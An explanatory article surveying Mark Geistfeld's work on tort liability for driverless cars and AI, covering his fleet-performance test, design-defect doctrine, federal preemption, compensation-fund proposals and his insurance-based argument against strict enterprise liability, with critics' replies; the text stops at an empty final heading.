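# Mark Geistfeld on tort liability for autonomous vehicles and AI

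## Who Mark Geistfeld is and the tort rules he works with

Mark Geistfeld is a professor at New York University School of Law who specialises in tort law, the part of civil law under which injured people sue for compensation. Since 2017 he has written about who should pay when an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an AI model, hurts someone. He mainly argues that existing American tort doctrine can handle most of these harms, so long as courts first analyse the technology correctly and find the older problem it resembles. In a May 2026 podcast interview, Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, he said of driverless-car crashes that "doctrine works here", and described the work on AI more generally as looking for analogies that "pretty regularly exist". But he suspects that courts will need some targeted rules of liability without fault for cases where a system's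 inner workings matter and nobody can reconstruct them. He also thinks the ideal regime combines tort law with regulation.

Many tort scholars expect the old rules to fail when AI causes harm. Geistfeld (2026) restates their case in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* before arguing against it. They reason that if no one can see how a model reached its decision, an injured person will rarely be able to prove that the developer was careless or the product defective. They therefore favour strict enterprise liability, under which a business pays for all the harm its activity or product causes and the victim does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association, argued similarly in *Driven to Safety* (2017) that strict liability for driverless cars would keep victims and governments from paying for collisions they could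 not control.

Others would turn to legislatures. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) calls for strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible for the harm, partly to keep EU member states from writing divergent rules. Missouri legislators have considered bills that would determine who is liable for autonomous-vehicle crashes. In *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles*, the Reason Foundation opposes the bills as premature and doubts that they would add any clarity to the common law, the law judges make by deciding cases.

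### Career and writings

Geistfeld has taught full-time at NYU since 1991. According to the American Law Institute's profile *Mark Geistfeld*, he holds a law degree and an economics doctorate from Columbia, clerked for a federal appeals judge and spent a year at each of two New York law firms. He still works as an expert witness in tort and insurance cases. He teaches torts, products liability and insurance, and much of his scholarship also deals with insurance. His general books include *Tort Law: The Essentials* (2008) and *Principles of Products Liability* (2020), now in its third edition.

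He came to AI through his work on autonomous vehicles. He published "A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles" in the *California Law Review* in 2017, when many people expected driverless cars to fill the roads within a few years. He proposed judging a driving system's design by the safety record of all the vehicles running it, and argued that ordinary doctrine plus two federal regulations would remove most of the manufacturers' legal uncertainty. In a 2018 article, he looked for what he called a "regulatory sweet spot" between federal rules and state liability. In the preface to his 2025 casebook, he wrote that working out who would be liable for a driverless crash felt like "a comprehensive final examination on product liability law". The remark also describes his method of applying every doctrine in the subject to new facts before concluding that one is missing.

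The European Commission commissioned the *Comparative Law Study on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in spring 2020. Geistfeld, Karner and Koch (2023) completed the manuscript that November, and the Commission published it in November 2021. The printed book is dated 2023. Ernst Karner and Bernhard Koch covered European tort law, using cars, lawnmowers, harvesters and drones as test cases. Geistfeld wrote the American part, which is mostly a survey, with annexes listing state legislation on driverless cars, including the statutes that already dealt with liability for a crash.

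By January 2024, according to NYU Law's *Beyond slip-and-fall*, he was also the reporter, or lead drafter, for a Uniform Law Commission committee on liability for automated technology. The Commission writes model statutes for states to adopt. That October, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, launched a project on civil liability for AI. NYU Law's *Mark Geistfeld named as Reporter for ALI's new Principles of the Law* announced his appointment to lead it, and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale is now the associate reporter. Geistfeld's drafts for the project become the Institute's position only after its Council and membership approve them, while his books and articles present his own views.

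The casebook, *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2025), came out in August 2025. It is a retitled and expanded version of an earlier textbook, with more than 50 review problems on AI-related harms and new main cases on social media platforms and Amazon's marketplace. In 2026 he published the insurance article and *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), both about when an AI company should pay without proof of fault.

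### A car hits a pedestrian

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk and breaks her leg. Her most familiar claim is negligence, against the driver. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) defines negligence law as a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries. To win, the pedestrian must prove four elements:

- **Duty.** The driver owed her reasonable care, as every driver does to people on or near the road.
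- **Breach.** The driver fell short of that care, say by reading a text message.
- **Causation.** An attentive driver would have stopped in time. If she stepped out from behind a van so late that nobody could have stopped, the claim fails here, however careless the driver was.
- **Harm.** She suffered an injury the law compensates, in this case the broken leg.

Breach is often hard to prove because "reasonable" is vague. The doctrine of negligence per se makes it more specific. If a driver runs a red light, the legislature has already decided what care required. In most states, an unexcused violation of a safety law counts as negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect people like the victim. The victim still has to prove causation and harm. A victim can use the same doctrine against a manufacturer that violates a federal vehicle safety standard.

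If the driver was attentive and braked but the car did not stop, the pedestrian can sue the manufacturer under strict products liability, which makes a commercial seller liable for harm caused by a defective product without proof of careless conduct. In the interview with Consumer Finance Monitor, Geistfeld explains that courts look at the provider's conduct in negligence cases and at the product's performance in products liability cases.

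If only the car that hit her has the defect, such as a cracked brake line, it is a manufacturing defect. The car departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable even if its quality control was excellent. If the whole model has brakes that are too weak for its weight, the defect is in the design. A warning defect can exist without a faulty part, for example if the automatic braking works poorly after dark and the manual never mentions it.

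Some victims cannot recover under either claim. In *Hammontree v. Jenner*, a California case from 1971, Thomas Jenner had an epileptic seizure at the wheel and crashed into a bicycle shop. Open Casebook uses the crash to show that products can injure people even when they work as they should. The jury did not find Jenner negligent, and the appeals court declined to hold drivers strictly liable for sudden illness, so the shop's owners recovered nothing. Strict enterprise liability would allow such victims to recover when a business caused the harm.

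When software replaces the driver, liability for a crash depends mostly on the products claim. The torts scholar Robert Rabin, interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets*, expects far fewer accident claims on roads dominated by driverless cars, but he expects a much larger share of them to allege product defects. He does not think recorded data will make those claims easy. The parties would have to argue about whether a reasonable alternative design for the software existed, which is a more technical dispute than whether a driver was looking at a phone.

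### The two Restatements and the tests for a bad design

Much of the vocabulary above comes from the American Law Institute's Restatements, which summarize decided cases as numbered rules with commentary. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the Institute adopted in 1964 and published the next year, is the founding text of strict products liability. According to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a free law textbook, the section makes sellers liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". The seller must be in the business of selling such products, but it is liable even if it took all possible care and had no contract with the person hurt. The Institute took no position on bystanders like the pedestrian, and courts later extended the rule to them. The vast majority of states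 adopted section 402A.

Under its consumer expectations test, a product was defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary buyer with the community's common knowledge would expect. The test is easy to apply when brakes fail on a dry road, but it helps much less with a collision-avoidance system because few buyers have a settled idea of how well one could work.

The case law grew greatly over the next three decades. Geistfeld puts section 402A at about 14 pages and its replacement at more than 300. The replacement, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability of 1998, divided defects into the three kinds already described, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* states that it supersedes section 402A. Manufacturing defects stayed under strict liability. For design defects, the drafters dropped consumer expectations as an independent test and required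 the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm at acceptable cost.

This is the risk-utility test. Suppose a better sensor would cut the chance that a car seriously injures a pedestrian over its lifetime from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and that such an injury costs $3 million. The sensor saves an expected $300 per car (0.0001 × $3,000,000). The design without it is defective if the sensor adds $200 to the cost of the car, counting any loss of usefulness, but not if it adds $400. Courts weigh precautions in negligence cases in much the same way, which is why the Third Restatement treats design liability as essentially negligence.

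Most courts did not follow them fully, and they did not have to. Restatement rules are not law, as Open Casebook explains, although judges generally treat them as persuasive and sometimes adopt them into state law. *Relying on Restatements* (2022) notes that every first-year law student learns to regard them as "highly persuasive" but not binding. Texas has gone further with a statute stating that Restatements are "not controlling", which *What is Persuasive Authority and When Does it Stop Being Persuasive* (2020) examines. A Restatement can also differ from the rule most courts follow, because a reporter may propose a better rule if they give reasons, according to The ALI Adviser. Nevada's supreme court, for example, declined to adopt the newer test for design defects and kept the consumer expectations test it had used since 1970. It did so in Ford's appeal against a $4.5 million jury award,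 which CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)* presents.

Masterman and Viscusi criticize both tests. They find the consumer expectations test ambiguous and ill-suited to complex products, and they think courts struggle to apply the several factors of the risk-utility test consistently. In a 2021 article, "Strict Products Liability 2.0", Geistfeld responds to such problems by making risk-utility analysis part of the consumer expectations test. When a product malfunctions, consumers know what they were entitled to expect, and liability is strict. When the complaint concerns the design, they usually do not know how safe the product could have been, so the court should use risk-utility analysis to work out what a well-informed consumer would have wanted. A motorcycle can pass this test because some informed buyers accept its obvious dangers, but a car without airbags fails. In his casebook,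 Geistfeld maintains that most courts already combine the tests this way.

In *Should the Expectations of Consumers Matter?*, a review for the online journal Jotwell, the torts scholar Gregory Keating (2022) finds the argument ingenious and often persuasive but doubts that it gives courts enough guidance. Well-informed consumers have different tastes for safety, and the combined test may reproduce the disagreement it is supposed to settle. Some leading cases also treat the two tests as separate grounds that can conflict, which is a real difficulty for a theory that claims to describe what courts do. In *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.*, a sport utility vehicle passed the risk-utility test because its high, narrow build suited off-road driving, but failed the consumer expectations test because it was unstable on ordinary roads. A test built around the buyer also fits pedestrians awkwardly, since they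 did not buy the car. In his 2017 article, Geistfeld gives them an ordinary negligence claim if the manufacturer designed the car to protect its customers at the expense of bystanders.

The 1998 Restatement also left open whether software is a product or a service, because its drafters found too few cases to say. The question matters a good deal for AI because the defect rules would apply if software is a product, while a person injured by a service would have to rely on negligence.

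### When federal law displaces a tort claim

All of these rules are state law, and they vary from state to state. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or a court can infer preemption. *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000) is the standard example for cars. A driver hurt in a 1987 Honda without an airbag argued that the lack of one made the design defective. The federal standard at the time deliberately let manufacturers phase in a mix of airbags and other restraints. The Supreme Court held that a state-law duty to install airbags would obstruct that plan, so her claim failed regardless of whether a jury would have found the design defective.

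Preemption gives a company selling the same driving software in fifty states a single standard to meet, but an injured pedestrian can lose her claim as a result. Geistfeld tried to limit that loss in his 2017 proposal by basing his two federal regulations on tort rules that most states already follow, so that they would displace claims only in the states that depart from the majority. Bills to set up a federal framework for driverless cars were moving through Congress at the time, but according to NYU Law, the effort stalled after a driverless Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

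## Judging driverless cars by the safety of the whole fleet

Geistfeld argues that when a driverless car crashes, the court should ask how well its operating system drives in general. Under his fleet-performance test, the best evidence of this is the record of all the cars that use the system. After an ordinary crash, by contrast, a court looks at what one driver did in the few seconds before it. Geistfeld thinks this is the wrong way to judge a driverless car because, as he explains in his 2017 article "A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles", a single operating system determines how every car in a fleet brakes, turns and gives way. The manufacturer has in effect trained one driver and put it in thousands of cars.

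The test covers only cars that drive themselves. If a human is supposed to supervise, Geistfeld would leave the case to ordinary negligence law. Pankey (2023) agrees in *Where Tech Meets Tort*, a survey of Geistfeld's approach, and gives the example of Joshua Brown, who died in 2016 when his Tesla hit a truck with Autopilot switched on. Federal investigators found that his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip, despite seven warnings from the car.

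### From fleet data to a legal defence

Carmakers already use quality control to deal with manufacturing defects, so Geistfeld concentrates on design and warnings. He argues that a manufacturer has met its design duty if premarket testing shows, with enough data, that its fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles.

Suppose that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, so the benchmark is half that rate, or 2, and that Fleet A tested at 1.8 and Fleet B at 2.4. A car from each fleet hits a cyclist who swerved around an opening car door, and each time an attentive human would have braked in time. A human driver who failed to brake would probably be negligent. But under Geistfeld's test, the cyclist hit by the Fleet A car loses her design claim, because the same software prevents more than half of the injury crashes human drivers would have had.

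The manufacturer of Fleet B cannot use this defence, even though its cars have 40% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Geistfeld treats "twice as safe" as enough to satisfy the duty, but falling short of that does not automatically make a manufacturer liable. The second cyclist would still have to prove a defect in the usual way, for instance by showing that a reasonable alternative design existed.

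Geistfeld states the factor of two in the article's abstract without deriving it. It does not follow from the risk-utility test, which compares a design with a better one the manufacturer could have used, rather than with a human driver. A wide margin is useful in practice because a fleet that is twice as safe as human drivers in testing is probably still safer than them even if the tests somewhat overestimated its safety.

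The manufacturer must also warn buyers that a working system will sometimes crash. Geistfeld would let it meet this duty by disclosing the car's risk-adjusted annual insurance premium. He expects insurers to price the fleet as a whole because its driving is predictable. If each car drives 12,000 miles a year and an injury crash costs the insurer $50,000 on average (again, invented figures), the expected annual cost per car is $1,080 for Fleet A (0.012 × 1.8 × $50,000), $1,440 for Fleet B and $2,400 for a human-driven car, before the insurer's expenses. A buyer who can't interpret a rate of 1.8 crashes per million miles can still compare those prices.

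This works less well for people who never buy the car. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells rides rather than cars. A passenger on a ten-minute trip has no reason to look up an annual premium, and a cyclist can't use one to avoid the risk.

### The liability that remains

A manufacturer that met both duties would not be immune. Pankey quotes Geistfeld's list of the claims that would survive:

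- Physical hardware malfunctions, for example because a sensor goes dead. The manufacturer is strictly liable.
- A programming error makes the operating system malfunction. Liability is strict here too.
- A third party hacks the system. Geistfeld would again apply strict liability, with "an important caveat" that he does not explain in the abstract.
- The manufacturer fails to adopt a reasonably safe design or give adequate warnings for safe deployment, say by not telling owners that the car cannot handle heavy snow. This is an ordinary products liability claim.
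- The manufacturer favours its customers over bystanders, who keep the negligence claim already described.

He would add negligence per se for any manufacturer that violates the federal regulations he proposes.

Whether fleet data matter to a manufacturer's liability depends on what counts as a programming error. If a mistyped line of code makes the car treat red lights as green, the system has plainly malfunctioned. It is harder to classify software that works as its engineers intended but predicts a cyclist's swerve half a second too late. If the late prediction is a malfunction, the manufacturer is strictly liable regardless of the fleet data. If it is part of the inherent risk of a working system, the design claim depends on the fleet data. Geistfeld has since tried to define malfunction more exactly.

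### Two regulations, or three

Geistfeld wants the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to set the testing standard rather than leave courts to work it out case by case. He proposes one regulation on premarket testing and another on disclosing the risk of a crash. Pankey counts three regulations because she lists separately a requirement that manufacturers update the software after sale when safety or cybersecurity problems appear. In her example, a car hits a black cat on a black road, a situation that never came up in testing. The manufacturer then sends a fix to every car in the fleet.

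The testing regulation would have to specify how many miles a system must drive, on which roads and in what conditions. NHTSA has the engineers to set these requirements, and the public could comment on its draft rules before they took effect. A manufacturer that complied would satisfy its tort duties in most states, and preemption would matter only in the other states.

He returned to the balance between federal and state law in "The Regulatory Sweet Spot for Autonomous Vehicles" (2018). In Tucker Ellis' *How Novel is Tort Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2019), a two-part podcast interview that covers the article's themes, he argues for performance rules, which set how safe a car must be and leave the engineering to the manufacturer. He says these rules would give manufacturers certainty without hampering innovation. He also says that the problem of protecting bystanders arises throughout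 tort law, not only with driverless cars.

Neither regulation helps much while a system is still being tested, because the system does not yet have the record that would justify the defence. Geistfeld (2018) discussed this testing period in *Why the Next Person Hit by a Driverless Car*, an essay for Time written after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Unlike Brown, who had chosen to use Autopilot, Herzberg had never agreed to take part in an experiment. A Senate bill, the AV START Act, would have barred tort claims for physical harm caused by testing until new federal rules were in place, which Geistfeld expected to take at least three to five years. He objected that this would turn people on public roads into guinea pigs. If Congress had to limit liability, he wanted it to copy the 1986 vaccine injury law, under which a tax on vaccines funds scheduled payments to injured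 people, who give up their right to sue.

### What an average can hide

A fleet can beat the benchmark and still have a flaw that would be cheap to fix. Suppose Fleet A handles left turns badly, and a $2 million software change would prevent 15 injury crashes over the next 100 million miles. If each crash costs $200,000, the change would prevent $3 million in harm. The unchanged software is defective under the ordinary risk-utility test, because the fix costs less than the harm it would prevent. But the manufacturer avoids liability under the fleet-performance test, because Fleet A's rate of 1.8 crashes per million miles beats the benchmark.

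Geistfeld would presumably reply that the duty to update covers flaws the manufacturer discovers after sale. That duty helps protect people who might be hurt later, but it leaves open whether people hurt before the update can recover damages. It also does little about a flaw the manufacturer knew of at launch and left in because the fleet's average safety was good enough. It would be strange if a manufacturer were free to leave in a flaw it could cheaply fix because its cars were the safest on the road overall.

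A fleet can also lower the overall crash rate while shifting risk from one group to another. Suppose that of the 4 crashes per million human-driven miles, 3.5 injure car occupants and 0.5 injure pedestrians. Fleet A could cut the rate for occupants to 1.2 but raise the rate for pedestrians to 0.6. Its total of 1.8 would pass the fleet-wide test, although 20% more crashes would injure pedestrians. Geistfeld's negligence claim for bystanders would help if the manufacturer had traded their safety for that of its customers. It is less clear that the claim would help if the sensors were simply poor at detecting pedestrians.

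Safety engineers have raised the same concern about regulation. Koopman's *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that manufacturers should avoid negligent driving behaviour and unequal risks as well as reduce total risk. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that net statistical safety is too abstract and that companies need to address "risk hot-spots". The campaign group Families for Safe Streets proposes a rule to deal with this problem, described in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026). Driverless cars would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average across the conditions they operate in, and never worse in any one of them. The second requirement would catch many hidden flaws, but only if regulators divided the conditions finely enough. A fleet that was poor at left turns could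 still pass a test that lumped all city driving together.

Any fixed threshold also weakens the economic incentive to improve safety beyond it. Once Fleet A is below 2, lowering its figure from 1.8 to 1.2 does nothing to reduce its manufacturer's design liability. The people the fleet injures, or their insurers, bear the remaining cost. Disclosing the premium restores some of the incentive, because a safer fleet is cheaper to insure and therefore easier to sell. But the premium reflects harm to a pedestrian only if the policy pays her, and a standard liability policy pays only when someone it covers is legally responsible. The argument for accepting a weaker incentive is that greater liability would raise the price of driverless cars and keep more people in human-driven ones, which are more dangerous.

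### Which human drivers, and over how many miles

How a crash is judged also depends on whether the car is compared with a human driver or with what its own equipment could do. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, note that a human driver would probably have hit Herzberg too, since she was crossing an unlit stretch of road at night. But the Uber car had lidar, a laser sensor that works in the dark far better than human eyes, so a crash that looks close to unavoidable for a human looks like a failure for the car. Uber made matters worse by setting the system not to brake in an emergency and relying on a safety driver, who was looking at her phone.

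Comparisons with human drivers also need to account for road type, because otherwise a company could make its cars look better or worse just by changing where they drove. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, used police-reported crashes and mileage from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas to build separate benchmarks for human drivers on freeways and on surface streets. Earlier benchmarks had covered only surface streets.

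On some measures, Waymo's cars already meet Geistfeld's threshold. When operating without a driver, they were involved in reportable crashes at a rate 68% lower than human drivers in the same areas and years, which makes them about three times as safe by that measure. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. If the threshold applied to each type of crash, the 40% reduction would fall short, but it is not obvious that being rear-ended should count against the software. These results also come from cars already in service, while Geistfeld's test requires data gathered before sale.

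In the headline of *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers "We Don't Know." Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are rare. In 2024, 39,345 people died on US roads over 3.3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers, and about 500 million to show that it was half as deadly. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, draws on a 2016 study of this problem, *Driving to safety*, to argue that policymakers will need measures besides side-by-side comparison.

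Injury crashes are common enough to measure sooner, but small differences still take a long time to confirm. With the invented numbers above, Fleet A would need to drive well over 100 million miles before its rate of 1.8 could be reliably distinguished from 2. A premarket rule requiring that many miles would keep a good system off the road for years, but if the rule required far fewer, legal protection would depend partly on luck.

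### Paying victims from a fund

In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose replacing the question of whether the design was defective with a federal fund, financed by the manufacturers, that pays for bodily injuries arising out of the operation of highly automated cars. Both cyclists in the example would be paid without proving a defect or comparing the fleet with anything. The proposal is a form of strict enterprise liability, modelled on workers' compensation.

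*Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Bloomberg Law, 2018) sets out the details of the scheme, which would start once about 25% of registered vehicles were highly automated. It would cover all medical expenses, up to $1 million in lost wages, up to $500,000 for specified lasting injuries and up to $1 million for a death. In return, victims would lose the right to sue over defects in the car, except for punitive damages in cases of egregious conduct. Ordinary insurance would still cover property damage, and owners who caused their own injuries, for example by neglecting software updates, could not claim.

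Manufacturers would at first pay according to market share, and later according to the number and severity of injuries involving their own cars. This avoids the problem with a threshold, because Fleet A's manufacturer would save money with every further crash it prevented. It would also pay for the left-turn crashes, so it would want to fix the software.

Abraham and Rabin object to keeping tort law mainly because technical disputes over alternative designs would be expensive. Rabin also predicted these disputes in his Stanford interview. He and Abraham expect them to become harder to settle as software grows more uniform and keeps learning on the road. Geistfeld agrees that juries should not pick apart the software after every crash, but he would use aggregate data instead and keep liability limited. They disagree most about whether liability costs will slow down a technology that saves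 lives. Geistfeld worries that they will, while Abraham and Rabin expect the effect to be small because the profits will be so large and the fund's charges predictable.

The fund would not end every dispute. Ellen Bublick, reviewing the proposal for Jotwell, points out that rain, road design and failures in the network linking the cars also cause crashes, so someone would still have to decide which injuries to attribute to the vehicle. She also finds the plan much less novel than its authors suggest, since scholars have long proposed enterprise liability for other products. *Commuting to Mars*, a published response, suggests that the scheme could fail if people start using cars differently. Some carmakers have moved towards paying for crashes voluntarily. Pankey cites Mercedes, which announced in 2022 that it would accept liability for its self-driving cars. A company that does this partly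 acts as its customers' insurer, and it has a reason to reduce crashes even where the law would not hold it liable.

### Federal rules since 2017

After the first bills stalled, a later attempt at a "skinny" bill also failed, according to the Federalist Society's *Tech Roundup Episode 13*. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) observed that existing federal standards did not address automated driving systems, so a car could meet every one of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". In March 2022 NHTSA issued a rule on protecting occupants in vehicles without steering wheels, but the rule did not set a benchmark for how well the software must drive.

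Others have proposed different roles for the agency. *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) proposes that NHTSA keep revising its rules using crash data and simulations. This would suit a technology that changes with every update better than a single premarket test would. Owens (2025), in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, also wants a national framework. He is a former acting administrator of NHTSA and now chief legal officer of Nuro, which has an interest in the outcome. In The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (May 2026), Mark Fagan still argued for federal safety standards. He would have the federal government define and certify the safety requirements and leave the cars' day-to-day operation to the states.

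## When AI developers should pay without proof of fault

A driverless fleet builds up a crash record that a court can compare with that of human drivers, but most AI systems have no comparable record. Suppose a doctor uses a diagnostic model that classifies a tumour on a scan as harmless, and the patient dies of cancer a year later. Neither her family nor the developer may be able to explain the error. Under strict enterprise liability, the developer would have to pay even if nobody could explain it.

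The economics of accidents also offers a more general justification for the rule. Shavell (2024) argues that a firm that pays for every accident will take all kinds of precautions, including those that courts cannot effectively enforce in negligence cases. A construction firm might replace an old crane with a safer one, for example, because it would have to pay for any crane accident. AI developers make many decisions of this kind, such as whether to test a model for another month before releasing it, and a jury would struggle to say how long a reasonable developer would have waited. Shavell also finds that only the United States limits strict liability by requiring that an activity be uncommon. Under that requirement, strict liability would become harder to apply to AI as more people used it.

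A developer is negligent if it fails to guard against a foreseeable harm. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the legal scholar Anat Lior says she thinks this test does not work for AI, because with AI both nothing and everything is foreseeable. Geistfeld answers this problem in his interview with Consumer Finance Monitor, where he says that a developer only has to foresee general kinds of risk. If it trains a diagnostic model only on white men, it can foresee that the model will do badly on other patients, even though it cannot know which ones. He accepts that some AI behaviour will be unforeseeable, but adds that this is true of people too.

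### Holding an AI agent to a human standard

Geistfeld also thinks that courts can often decide a case without knowing how the model works. His example is an online financial transaction with an AI agent. Companies use such agents to save on human labour rather than to improve safety, and people can coordinate with them only if they behave much as a reasonable person would. A court could therefore hold the agent to the standard of reasonable human care. Suppose a customer asks a bank's agent to pay a $9,000 invoice and it sends $90,000. A careful clerk would have checked the amount, so the court could find that the agent fell short by looking only at what it did, as it would with a clerk.

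Geistfeld offers this benchmark only as "plausible as a first cut". It uses the language of negligence, but it can make a company liable without any fault of its own. The bank may have tested the agent thoroughly and still have to pay because the agent behaved carelessly. Employers already bear this kind of liability when careless employees hurt people on the job.

The human benchmark works less well for a system that outperforms people overall but makes odd mistakes. Suppose radiologists miss 5 tumours in 100 and a model misses 2. One of those 2 is so obvious that no radiologist would have missed it. If courts judged the model scan by scan, the developer would pay for that tumour even though the model saves lives. Geistfeld avoids this problem with driverless cars by using fleet data, and he suggests the human benchmark only for systems that replace labour. But a hospital might buy the same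 model both to save radiologists' time and to catch more cancers, so the choice of benchmark could decide the case.

Kenneth Abraham, who co-wrote the proposal for a driverless-car compensation fund, and Catherine Sharkey also think that courts can resolve claims despite the black box. Their *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) points out that negligence, design-defect rules and torts such as defamation can all depend on outcomes, so a court need not know how the model reached its decision. They think choosing among the rules will be harder, because they would apply negligence to some uses of AI and products liability, strict liability or new legislation to others. Geistfeld takes a similar view, since his own answer on the black box is "it depends". Ramakrishnan, his associate reporter, also prefers negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products run.

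Geistfeld falls back on targeted strict liability where the inner workings do matter. Developers will partly determine how many such cases there are. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, shows that the best rule for medical AI depends on what can be learned from the record of a case, and that developers can design that record with future lawsuits in mind. If carelessness can't be proved without a log, a developer gains by not keeping one. Imposing strict liability whenever the log is missing would reverse that incentive.

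### Insuring the same loss twice

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld argues that strict enterprise liability could leave people worse off even if it made AI safer. When an AI system injures someone, their health insurance usually pays for the treatment. If the company is also liable, it passes the premium for its liability insurance on to consumers through its prices, so they pay for two policies that cover the same injury.

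The invented figures below show how this could outweigh a gain in safety. In this example, liability insurance costs 50 cents in overhead, such as legal fees and administration, for every dollar it pays out. Most victims cannot prove their case under negligence.

| | Negligence | Strict enterprise liability |
|---|---|---|
| Losses from injuries | $100 | $90 |
| Amount liability insurers pay out | $10 | $90 |
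| Overhead on that amount | $5 | $45 |
| Total cost (losses plus overhead) | $105 | $135 |

The overhead is an extra cost, but the payouts are not, because that money goes to victims or back to their health insurers. Strict liability prevents $10 of injuries but adds $40 of overhead. To break even, it would have to cut losses to $70 (70 × 1.5 = 105).

The result is sensitive to the overhead. At 20 cents per dollar, strict liability would break even at $85. Strict liability might also have lower overhead per dollar than negligence, since nobody would have to pay experts to argue about the software. If overhead were 20 cents per dollar under strict liability and $1 under negligence, strict liability would cost $108 in total and negligence $110.

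The example may also understate the gain in safety. A company that pays for only a tenth of the harm it causes has little reason to prevent the rest, so making it pay for everything might cut injuries by far more than 10%. When negligence is harder to prove, strict liability requires more extra insurance but is also likely to improve safety more. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that the insurance argument alone cannot settle.

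The totals also understate how much some victims would gain. The company's insurance would not duplicate existing coverage for people without health insurance, and many people who have health insurance are not covered for lost wages. A pedestrian who never rides in driverless cars also does not pay for the manufacturer's insurance through fares. Geistfeld's argument is most persuasive when the people at risk are insured customers who pay the higher prices.

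### Where his critics disagree

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), also starts from first-party insurance but reaches the opposite conclusion for physical injuries. Health and disability insurers do not raise a customer's premium when she starts using a risky AI product, so she has no financial reason to avoid it or demand a safer one. Logue and Jon Hanson had described this problem in *The First Party Insurance Externality* (1990) and used it to argue for enterprise liability even when the consumer's own carelessness contributed to the accident. Geistfeld treats existing health cover as a reason not to pay for more insurance, while Logue thinks it leaves the company as the only party that will respond to the cost of accidents.

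Logue would impose enterprise liability only under three conditions:

- The company can reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else who would respond to liability.
- Consumers do not respond to the risk, because of their insurance and their cognitive biases.
- The remaining risk consists of separate accidents that an insurer can pool.

He thinks driverless cars, medical AI and robots meet all three conditions. The last condition is doubtful for driverless cars, because one operating system runs the whole fleet and a bad update could cause hundreds of crashes in a day. Logue thinks financial AI doesn't meet that condition, because a falling market hurts every client at once. For financial AI, he would rely on a heightened duty of care, fiduciary duties of loyalty and strict liability for failures of execution. The $90,000 payment looks like a failure of execution, so he and Geistfeld would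 probably both make the bank pay. They mainly disagree about physical harm.

Even there, the strength of the insurance argument depends largely on how victims are paid. Logue sketches a federal compensation statute modelled on workers' compensation, with scheduled benefits for financial and non-financial losses. Officials would decide claims, and victims could no longer sue under state tort law for the harms the statute covered. Paying from a schedule should cost much less than litigation. If overhead fell to 10 cents per dollar, strict liability would cost $99 in the invented example (90 × 1.1), less than the $105 under negligence. The insurance argument is therefore weaker against Logue's statute than against strict liability in the courts. But Logue thinks courts could also move towards enterprise liability case by case without the statute, and then Geistfeld's objection about cost would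 apply in full.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many existing policies already cover it "silently", without mentioning AI. Abraham and Sharkey expect policies written specifically for AI to grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

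Insurers are moving to reduce the silent coverage. Policyholder Pulse reports that the body that drafts standard policy forms has introduced three optional AI clauses for general liability policies, including one meant to exclude generative AI entirely. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when policies come up for renewal. These exclusions could leave companies uninsured for a time but could also create the demand for separate AI policies that Abraham and Sharkey expect.

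Their optimism does not really contradict Geistfeld. They are concerned with whether companies will be able to buy insurance, while he assumes they can and counts what it costs consumers. If a large market for AI insurance develops, more policies will duplicate what health insurers already cover.

### The perfection tax

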